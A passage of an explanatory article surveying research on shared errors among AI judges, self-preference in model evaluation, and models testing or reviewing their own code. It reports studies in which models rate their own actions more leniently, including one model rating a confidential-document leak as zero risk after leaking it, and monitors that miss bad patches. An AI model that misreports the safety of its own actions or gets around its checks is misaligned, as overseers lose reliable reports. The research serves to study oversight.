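| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
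| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

All the studies found less overlap across families, but the difference was usually modest. It was largest in the Amazon study, where two judges of the "same family" were the same model with different prompts. In *Nine Judges*, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

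The strongest case for an outside assessor comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual knowledge. In the main comparison, which used 21 models from four families, one model solved a problem, and another (or the same one) reasoned about the solution and then marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model is right 60% of the time and 80% of the answers its assessor accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. This is how much accuracy would improve if the first model tried again until the assessor accepted an answer.

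Models gained least from checking their own work, more from an assessor in the same family, and most from an assessor in a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, even when the two came from different families.

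Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models from five families judge fixed claims, and measured how often both models accepted a false one. Under one method of reading the models' judgments, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and cross-family pairs 8.9%. Under the other, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so using a model from a different family did not help.

A lower correlation made so little difference because joint error has a chance part as well as a correlated part. Among the families with more than one model, and with the first way of reading judgments, changing family reduced the correlated part from 4.9% of false claims to 3.8%, while the chance part stayed at about 5%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so family alone is a weak guide for a company choosing an assessor.

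The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their assessors had different tasks. Lu and colleagues had assessors judge solutions written by another model, so an answer that resembled the assessor's own could mislead it. Gorbett and colleagues used claims from existing datasets, which neither model had written. They note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, in which case switching to an assessor from a different model family could matter more than their results suggest.

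The tasks also differ. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, so an assessor can find a mistake in a puzzle it could not have solved itself. Checking whether a historical claim is true takes the same knowledge as making it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in logic and mathematics than in factual recall, while Gorbett and colleagues' datasets consist of factual statements, reading questions and the sentiment of film reviews. The appliance maker's letters are probably closer to those datasets than to logic or mathematics, since an assessor that doesn't understand "left a mark" has no other way to check the answer.

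Differences in ability complicate both comparisons. When a strong model assesses other families, it often assesses weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and may make more obvious mistakes. This may explain some of the benefit that Lu and colleagues attribute to a different family. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, differences in ability instead added errors to the cross-family pairs. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Even without them, though, joint acceptance fell by at most one point.

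The benefit of using an assessor from a different model family also depends on how often the producing model is wrong. Suppose an assessor accepts every right answer, and switching to one from a different family reduces the share of wrong answers accepted from 40% to 30%. If the producing model is wrong 40% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 79% to 83%. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the share rises only from 95.7% to 96.8%.

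Another reason strong models gain little from checking themselves may be that their first answers already include a check. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

### Judges with a different design

If models from different developers are too alike, a different kind of model might do better. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so it does not reason in words before it decides. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three recent language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models judged about 5,000 pairings of a piece of work with a rubric criterion, all of which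 people had also judged. The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much.

The two kinds of judge made largely the same mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded work and checked how three language models had judged the same 84 cases. In 96% of their verdicts, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev. Judges that are all a little too harsh would often match anyway, so the researchers also counted how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other work with the same criterion and human score. From this they expected 50% of the verdicts to match. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors as the cheaper ones did.

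Shared mistakes limit the gain from a money-saving arrangement in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. The arrangement beats the better judge only if the cheap judge is right on some cases that the better one would get wrong. With Jev as the cheap judge and the faster language models behind it, the gain over the best single judge never exceeded 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the confidence threshold. The arrangement did cut costs, often by more than half.

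"Wrong" here means different from the human score, and people often disagreed with each other. Jev made 72 confident errors on work that several people had scored, and in 62 of those cases the scorers had disagreed. Some of these shared errors may therefore be defensible readings of a vague criterion.

### Why models share mistakes

The cause of the overlap affects who could catch the shared errors. If two models fail on a letter because it is ambiguous, a careful clerk may fail too, but if they fail because they learned from the same misleading text, a clerk who never read that text would probably do better.

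Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, but this is hard to test because many developers do not disclose what they train on, and the evidence is mostly indirect. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, two models with the same base architecture matched on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, after the researchers allowed for company and accuracy. The Decider is a rare case where the training data are partly public. Its published training code labels artificial examples with an OpenAI model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch could not find out how many of these examples were used in training, so they cannot say how much they contributed to the shared errors.

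Shared training methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason through problems. Afterwards the models solved more problems and became better at assessing other families' answers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. This shows that the training changed which errors a model misses, but not that similar training leads different developers' models to the same errors. *Nine Judges* provides some evidence that it might. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

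Some of the overlap may come from hard or ambiguous items, such as the letter that mentions only "a sore hand". *Nine Judges* tested how much by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The shuffle preserved the effect of difficulty but broke every other link between the judges, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The overlap also persisted on easy items. Where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges. But the test measures difficulty by how much people disagree, so it would miss items that are hard for models but easy for people.

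Mislabelled items have a similar effect, since two accurate models will both appear wrong on them. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain most of the overlap, because Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 on a set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

A tendency to say yes also increases shared errors, because it raises each model's error rate on false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' answers without adjustment, pairs of models jointly accepted 30% of false claims. The figure fell to 13% after they adjusted the threshold so that the models said yes less often. This kind of shared error is relatively easy to reduce because changing the threshold does not require a new model.

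Incomplete grading instructions may also cause shared errors. On six of the seven sets of graded work, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubric does not state, such as how many minor errors an essay can have and still get the top score. If so, a judge from any developer would make the same mistake, and a better rubric would help more than a different model. The researchers propose to test this by showing the judges a sample essay for each score.

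## Leniency towards one's own work

AI models often assess their own work, as when a coding agent reviews a program it has just written. A model may let a mistake through because of a shared error or self-preference, but only self-preference should shrink when the model has no indication that the work is its own. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much of the observed leniency is self-preference.

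### Why a preference for one's own answers proves little

The simplest measure of leniency is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's, but this can make a judge look more or less biased than it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 clinical questions from US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, which is not necessarily a sign of extreme bias, because the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even though it placed them above only 30.2% of the competing answers.

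The study's main measure therefore keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the judge favours its own answer. All eight judges had positive numbers, which averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This removes differences in the quality of the answers, but not differences in what the judges know. A model that is wrong about a drug's dose will write the wrong dose and then rank that answer higher than better-informed judges do, so the measure counts some shared errors as self-preference. Taste has a similar effect, since a model trained to prefer thorough answers may both write them and rank them higher. The researchers have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so it is unclear how often the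 outside judges were right.

Human preferences offer a reference outside the panel. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a public set of 33,000 dialogues in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. Three weaker models showed the reverse pattern, agreeing with people less often when people preferred the models' own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other AI models in place of people, which is cheaper but allows any bias those models share with the judge to affect the reference.

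Even agreement with people doesn't show whether a judge is lenient towards its own work, because the cases that a strong model loses are not typical. They may be unusually hard, or so close that people's choices depended on taste. A judge that is unsure which answer is better will often pick the worse one, whoever wrote it.

### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) introduced the idea that models favour their own work because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other models with 73.5% accuracy.

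The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Five hundred examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. This fits the idea that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and his co-authors acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove it. They also swapped the labels identifying who had written each summary. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the swap made no clear difference.

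Wataoka and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a judge favours familiar wording and its own wording is the most familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, and which tends to be low for text the model wrote. Of the six judges for which they could calculate perplexity, most favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written the answer. Perplexity values were not available for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so the explanation has the least support there.

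If recognition causes the bias, a model assessing another model's work should be free of it. Familiarity, by contrast, should also make a model somewhat lenient towards the work of other models that write in a similar way.

### How much favouritism remains after controls

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which appeared in January 2026, deals with the problem of hard cases by using a stand-in, which is another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge votes on its own wrong answer and on the stand-in's, each time against the same right answer:

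self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for stand-in's wrong answer)

On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65.4%, about 23 percentage points more than the 42% it gave the stand-ins' wrong answers. Most results shrank much further. Over 37,448 comparisons, the stand-ins accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the preference reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for their own inferior summaries (as judged by GPT-5) than for a stand-in's.

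Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. Qwen 2.5 72B still showed an excess of 10 to 20 points in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, though each figure is based on at most 50 questions. Because a stand-in's wrong answer could be more or less convincing than the judge's own, the researchers repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent.

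This is little reassurance to anyone who wants mistakes corrected, because a judge that votes for a wrong answer lets the error through no matter who wrote it. A judge that votes almost as readily for another model's identical wrong answer probably shares the error, so hiding authorship would leave most of the apparent favouritism in place.

In April 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to measure models' bias towards their own answers without human labels or known answers (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*). Two AI models used a ten-point scale to score the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 prompts. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points, and asked each of the 20 models to choose between its own answer and an equally good one. A choice counted as firm only if the model made it in both orders of presentation.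 The researchers then subtracted a baseline from the share of firm choices for the model's own answer. The baseline was the share of firm choices for a preselected answer when both answers came from other models.

An AI judge can evidently be too harsh on its own work as well as too lenient. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

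Yang and colleagues want the baseline to remove general preferences of style, but it includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer in turn as the preselected one. It therefore always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chose firmly, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. In the medical study, AI judges ranked an answer twice as long about 1.3 places higher. The definition of "equally good" also depends on the preferences of the two scoring models, although three human experts agreed with it on about 80% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

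*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether the leniency extends to models from the same family. The researchers collected 9,312 judgments from four families of openly available models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), with every family judging every pairing in both orders. The obvious measure of bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, followed answer quality almost exactly across the four families. Qwen, whose answers were the best, appeared strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, while Yi, whose answers were the worst, appeared not to be biased at all.

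Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same model family. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. On the pairs for which they had human opinions of the answers, adjusting for those opinions did not reduce the effect.

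The study also tested familiarity. On average, each word or word fragment of an answer was about twice as predictable to a judge when the answer came from the judge's own family. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61%. Familiarity may not have caused that fall, since something else could make the same text both predictable and well liked. Still, the result fits the familiarity account better than strict self-recognition, because no judge in the study assessed its own answers.

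### What labels of authorship do

In an experiment from August 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*) gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made story elements, each a single sentence about an event, style, character or setting. Each model repeatedly chose the 20 it found most useful for a story, and the models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Because the models wrote no text, their selections carried no writing style, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

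Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the selections, because at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

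In the second part, the prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these descriptions were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of the selection's true source. Six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. In a smaller repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the score for feasibility.

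The blind result seems to contradict the medical study, where every judge favoured its own answers without any labels. The difference in materials probably explains this. When a model judges its own medical answer, the wording is its own, and any errors in what it learned about medicine affect both the answer and the judgement. The story selections were worded the same way for everyone and had no right answer. Chae and colleagues take their result as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, because a judge should find its own pattern of choices familiar. But Wataoka and colleagues' account concerns familiar wording, which this experiment held constant.

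Model names are a less reliable cue than the words "your own". *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever wrote the text. This makes Claude look biased towards itself and Gemini against itself, when both may only be responding to the names' reputations. In the medical study, naming the author of every answer slightly reduced the average self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

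Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three recent models on four human-written documents and changed only the stated filename. On average, crediting the judge's own model family in the filename instead of a rival changed the mark by at most 0.1 points out of ten, and the direction varied. Effects on single documents could be larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but a book excerpt 0.56 points lower.

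### The same action after the model's own turn

Authorship can also be apparent from the layout of a conversation. A chat consists of alternating turns by a user and an assistant, and anything in an assistant turn appears to the model as its own earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested what happens when a model rates the same action in different positions. Their main test used real software problems and went as follows:

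1. The model writes a patch, which is a change to a program that should fix a reported fault.
2. The researchers run the project's own tests. Whether the patch passes is the ground truth.
3. The model rates how correct the patch is in a fresh context, where a user presents it as a proposed change and the conversation contains nothing else.
4. The researchers also obtain a rating after the model's own turn. The patch appears as the assistant's previous message, and the user asks for a rating of it.
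5. In a third version, the model writes the patch and rates it within a single reply.

The patch stays the same, so neither its quality nor its wording can explain a difference between the ratings.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separate good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 after the model's own turn and 0.89 within the same reply.

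The loss came mainly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of passing ones. Leniency does the most harm here, because an equal rise in all ratings would keep their order the same, and a higher pass mark would cancel it.

Other tasks showed the same tendency. The researchers planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the patches with the security flaw. In one such setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after leaking it. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before it answered did not consistently reduce the leniency.

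Telling the model who wrote the patch had a much weaker effect. In a fresh context, the researchers told the model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Relative to the length of each scale, this is fairly close to the effect that Chae and colleagues found. The two studies differ mainly in what they compare this effect with, and it is small compared with the effect of presenting the patch in the model's own turn.

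Developers could easily miss the problem because they usually test a monitor, a model that checks for bad actions, on a fixed set of saved examples. A developer might collect patches written by people or other models, insert them as the assistant's previous message, and ask the monitor to rate them. This layout matches real use, but the monitor did not write the patches. In Khullar and colleagues' code test, the AUROC for such patches was 0.99 in both layouts, so the developer would see no harm in asking the model to check its own work at the end of a conversation. In use, the monitor would rate patches it had just written, and the AUROC would be 0.89 or 0.92. A pass mark chosen on the saved examples would therefore let through more bad patches than expected.

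The effect can still appear when models rate saved examples. In a set of computer tasks involving scam emails and fake warnings, ratings shifted even though the models had not chosen the actions. Khullar and colleagues also used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in an agent that has worked for hours is unknown.

### What a blind or fresh assessment removes

Hiding the author's name removes only the effect of the name, which is sometimes close to zero and sometimes a bias against the judge's own work. The judge can still favour wording that is familiar to it. Using a judge from another model family reduces this bias, as does asking more specific questions. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

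Starting a fresh context takes little effort and removes the extra leniency a model shows towards work that appears in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and any necessary background into a new conversation. In their code test, this almost completely solved the problem, because the model could already tell good patches from bad ones when they appeared in a user's message.

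A new conversation cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted errors in work by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the model review it. A review in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, and a single review in the session that had produced the work found 28.3%. A second review in the original session found 22.7% and raised more false alarms. Song first reported that the fresh session did better than a single review in the original session, but withdrew that claim after discarding a run with unverifiable records. In every condition, the model missed more than 70% of the errors.

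Suppose the appliance maker uses one model both to label letters by whether they report an injury and to check those labels, and 100 labels are wrong. The model got 70 wrong because it misreads those letters every time, and the other 30 by chance. If it checks the labels in the same conversation, it might approve all 70 of the repeatable errors and 20 of the chance ones. In a new conversation, it could catch most of the 30 chance errors, but it would still approve the other 70 because it would misread those letters again, for example by taking "left a mark" to mean a stain.

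## Code review and tests written by the model that wrote the code

In the survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organisations let a coding agent check its own work. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has an interest in the subject. The 47% figure does not measure how much code is reviewed this way.

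In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code without following every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. When an AI review tool flags a problem, 74% always or usually have a person verify it. That removes false alarms, but it can't reveal problems the tool missed.

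In a separate 2026 report from LeadDev, 68% of respondents said AI had already influenced how they review code, and 86% of those respondents use it to look for problems before a person does. But a person doesn't always review the code afterward. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes that AI agents wrote and GitHub projects merged in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer on record. The sample is small, and someone may have read the code without leaving a review.

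### How a misreading gets into the tests

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The line that makes the comparison is called an assertion. Suppose the appliance maker lets customers return a product "within 30 days of delivery", and counts day 30 as in time. A model writes a function to apply this rule, and then a test for the function:

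```python
def can_return(days_since_delivery):
    return days_since_delivery < 30

def test_can_return():
    assert can_return(10) == True
    assert can_return(30) == False
    assert can_return(45) == False
```

The function wrongly refuses a customer on day 30. The test covers day 30, but its second assertion expects the wrong answer, so the test passes. The test also makes the mistake harder to fix. If an engineer later changes `<` to `<=`, the test will fail, and the correction will look like a new bug.

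The model may have written the wrong assertion by reading the function and copying what it does. Or it may have misread "within 30 days" a second time, which would be a shared error. Hiding the function from the model prevents the copying but not the second misreading.

### Tests written before and after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much it matters whether the model has the code. They gave five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) programming tasks from three public benchmarks, which range from introductory Python exercises to problems that need outside software libraries. The experiment then went as follows:

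1. Each model wrote ten programs per task from the task description.
2. The researchers ran the benchmark's own tests and kept only programs that gave at least one wrong answer. They excluded programs that crashed.
3. They also dropped programs that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any test would expose those faults. From the rest they kept one program per task, the one that failed the fewest tests.
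4. The same model wrote tests for its faulty program, with or without access to the code.
5. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program. They detected 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone, as it would if the tests came first. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

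Authorship doesn't seem to be the main reason detection fell. When the researchers gave the model both the code and the description in a new conversation, detection was about 13 points lower than with the description alone, roughly the same loss as in the original conversation. By contrast, the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured depended on the code appearing in the model's own turn.

Once a model had the code, it made little use of the description. Tests based on both detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Detection stayed about 13 points below the description-only result whether the researchers asked the model to reason step by step or to question and correct its finished tests. When asked to question and correct its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, which found fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

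Line coverage, a common measure of the share of a program's lines that the tests run, would not have revealed the problem. It averaged over 95% for every model, whether the model had only the description or the code as well.

Even when the model wrote tests without seeing the code, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. But they also chose tasks that the same model had already got wrong, and a model that misreads "within 30 days" while writing a program will probably often misread it while writing a test. It's unclear from the study how many of the missed faults come from such shared errors, because no other model or person wrote tests for the same programs.

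A developer would also find it harder to benefit from the 25% than the figure implies. The researchers had a correct program for comparison, so they could discount failures caused by incorrect tests. A developer has only a failing test and must work out whether to change the test or the program.

In a second study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the first study, looked at why tests miss faults. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from the same five models and set aside the 59% whose faults almost any test would reveal. They then took the remaining fault that was hardest to detect for each task, which left 6,066, and ran AI-written tests that they had selected for high coverage.

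The tests made the program produce a wrong result for 32% to 39% of these faults, depending on the measure of coverage, but flagged it for only 1% to 2%. More coverage would do little for tests like these, because they lack the correct expected results. Hiding the code and having the models write new assertions from the task description raised detection by about 6.6 points.

### Tests misled by other people's bugs

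A model can copy a bug into a test even if it didn't write the bug. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write tests for 318 faulty methods (small units of Java code) and for the developers' fixed versions of them. The bugs were real ones from the histories of 17 open-source projects.

Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one, as the test of `can_return` would. An effective test does the reverse. One of the methods is meant to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The faulty version returned "false" for such a pair, and a model given that version wrote a test asserting that "false" was correct.

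From fixed code, 0.46% of the models' tests were misguided and 8.51% were effective. From faulty code, 3.84% were misguided and only 2.98% effective. The percentages are small because most tests try inputs that the bug doesn't affect. Nobody has the fixed code when they need to find a bug, so the researchers also tried replacing the faulty code with a description. They asked the model to describe what the method was meant to do without quoting the code, and then to write tests from that description:

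| What the model had when it wrote the tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with at least one effective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Faulty code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| The description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

The description helped much more when it replaced the code than when it accompanied it. A description that a model derives from faulty code can repeat the bug, so such a description is a weaker safeguard than a specification from a person who knows what the program is for. The most surprising result is in the last row: given only the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding code, the models found bugs in more methods than they did when given the faulty code.

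More capable models may be more easily misled by faulty code. The models that wrote the highest share of effective tests when given fixed code also tended to write the highest share of misguided tests when given faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. This may be because a model that reads code more accurately also writes tests that more closely match what the code does, including its bugs.

Using a different model to write the tests may therefore help little if it also works from the code. Zhao and colleagues used three openly available models to calculate how probable each test was when the prompt contained the faulty code and when it contained the fixed code. Misguided tests were more probable with the faulty code, even though models from other developers had written them. The cross-family results in the earlier section concerned errors that two models make separately, whereas here the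 faulty code makes different models more likely to make the same error.

### A reviewer built on the same model as the writer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer is the same underlying model that writes the code, given a different task. It can search a project's whole code base and run programs, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day.

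The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. OpenAI's researchers want to know whether the reviewer keeps an advantage over the writer, and whether the model learns to get around its own checks. They acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement of this". From proxies such as these rates, they conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" and that oversight has not meaningfully weakened.

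These figures can't support that conclusion. The share of comments that authors act on measures how often the reviewer is right when it comments, and a shared error produces no comment. Suppose human-written and AI-written changes each contain 200 serious bugs. In the human-written changes, the reviewer finds 100 bugs and makes 89 pointless comments, so authors act on 53% of its comments. In the AI-written changes, it shares more of the writer's errors and finds only 50 bugs, with 59 pointless comments, so authors act on 46%. The reviewer misses 150 bugs instead of 100, but the share of comments that authors act on is only seven points lower.

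The total number of comments would fall too in this example, from 189 to 109. But the team gives no figure for human-written changes to compare with the 36%, and a lower number could also mean that the AI-written code had fewer bugs. The 46% doesn't entirely reflect human judgment either, because authors often use Codex to deal with the comments.

The team also measured what share of known issues the reviewer found with different amounts of computation. The reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would Codex's bugs being harder to find, for instance if Codex avoids the simple bugs that people leave behind. The test may well understate the effect of shared errors, because every known issue came from an earlier review model's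 comment that a person then confirmed. If both generations of the model overlook the same kind of mistake, the test contains no examples of it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, which is closer to an independent outcome than their other evidence. This is encouraging, but they give no numbers and don't separate AI-written changes from human-written ones. They also tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, which means it misses more bugs, and they warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

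A model reviewing its own code can still find serious problems. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed 18 pieces of work from one software team. Two to four models reviewed each piece, and a person, with help from Claude, decided which findings were real. Some reviewers were from the model family that had written the code, working in a separate session. They missed defects that other families caught, but found the most consequential defects that the other models missed.

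Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 were found by only one model, and a typical model missed about half of the defects in the work it reviewed. On average, one provider's models found 34% of all the defects and two providers' models found 57%. Part of that increase is not evidence for using an outside reviewer, because no piece of work went to all five providers, so adding a provider also added work that the first had never reviewed. Stone also had no repeated reviews of the same work by the same model, so some of the gain might come from any second review, even by the same model. The 154 defects exclude any that every model missed.

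### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers tried to make software errors independent long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and explains that it was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

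Duplicate parts work well in hardware because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this doesn't immediately apply to software, where failures come from design mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 independently prepared versions of a program would fail independently. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on substantially more tests than independence would predict.

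When failures are rare, even a weak correlation makes shared failures much more common. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 100 million. With an error correlation of 0.1, both will fail on about one in 100,000, a thousand times as often.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work, and said that it had examined one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Extra versions can help even when their failures are not independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, the two programs fail together only a tenth as often as each one fails. It would still be a mistake to design an aircraft around an expected rate of one joint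 failure in 100 million.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that life-critical software has to fail so rarely that no experiment can justify assuming separate versions fail independently. They also find the informal arguments for independence too weak to replace experimental evidence.

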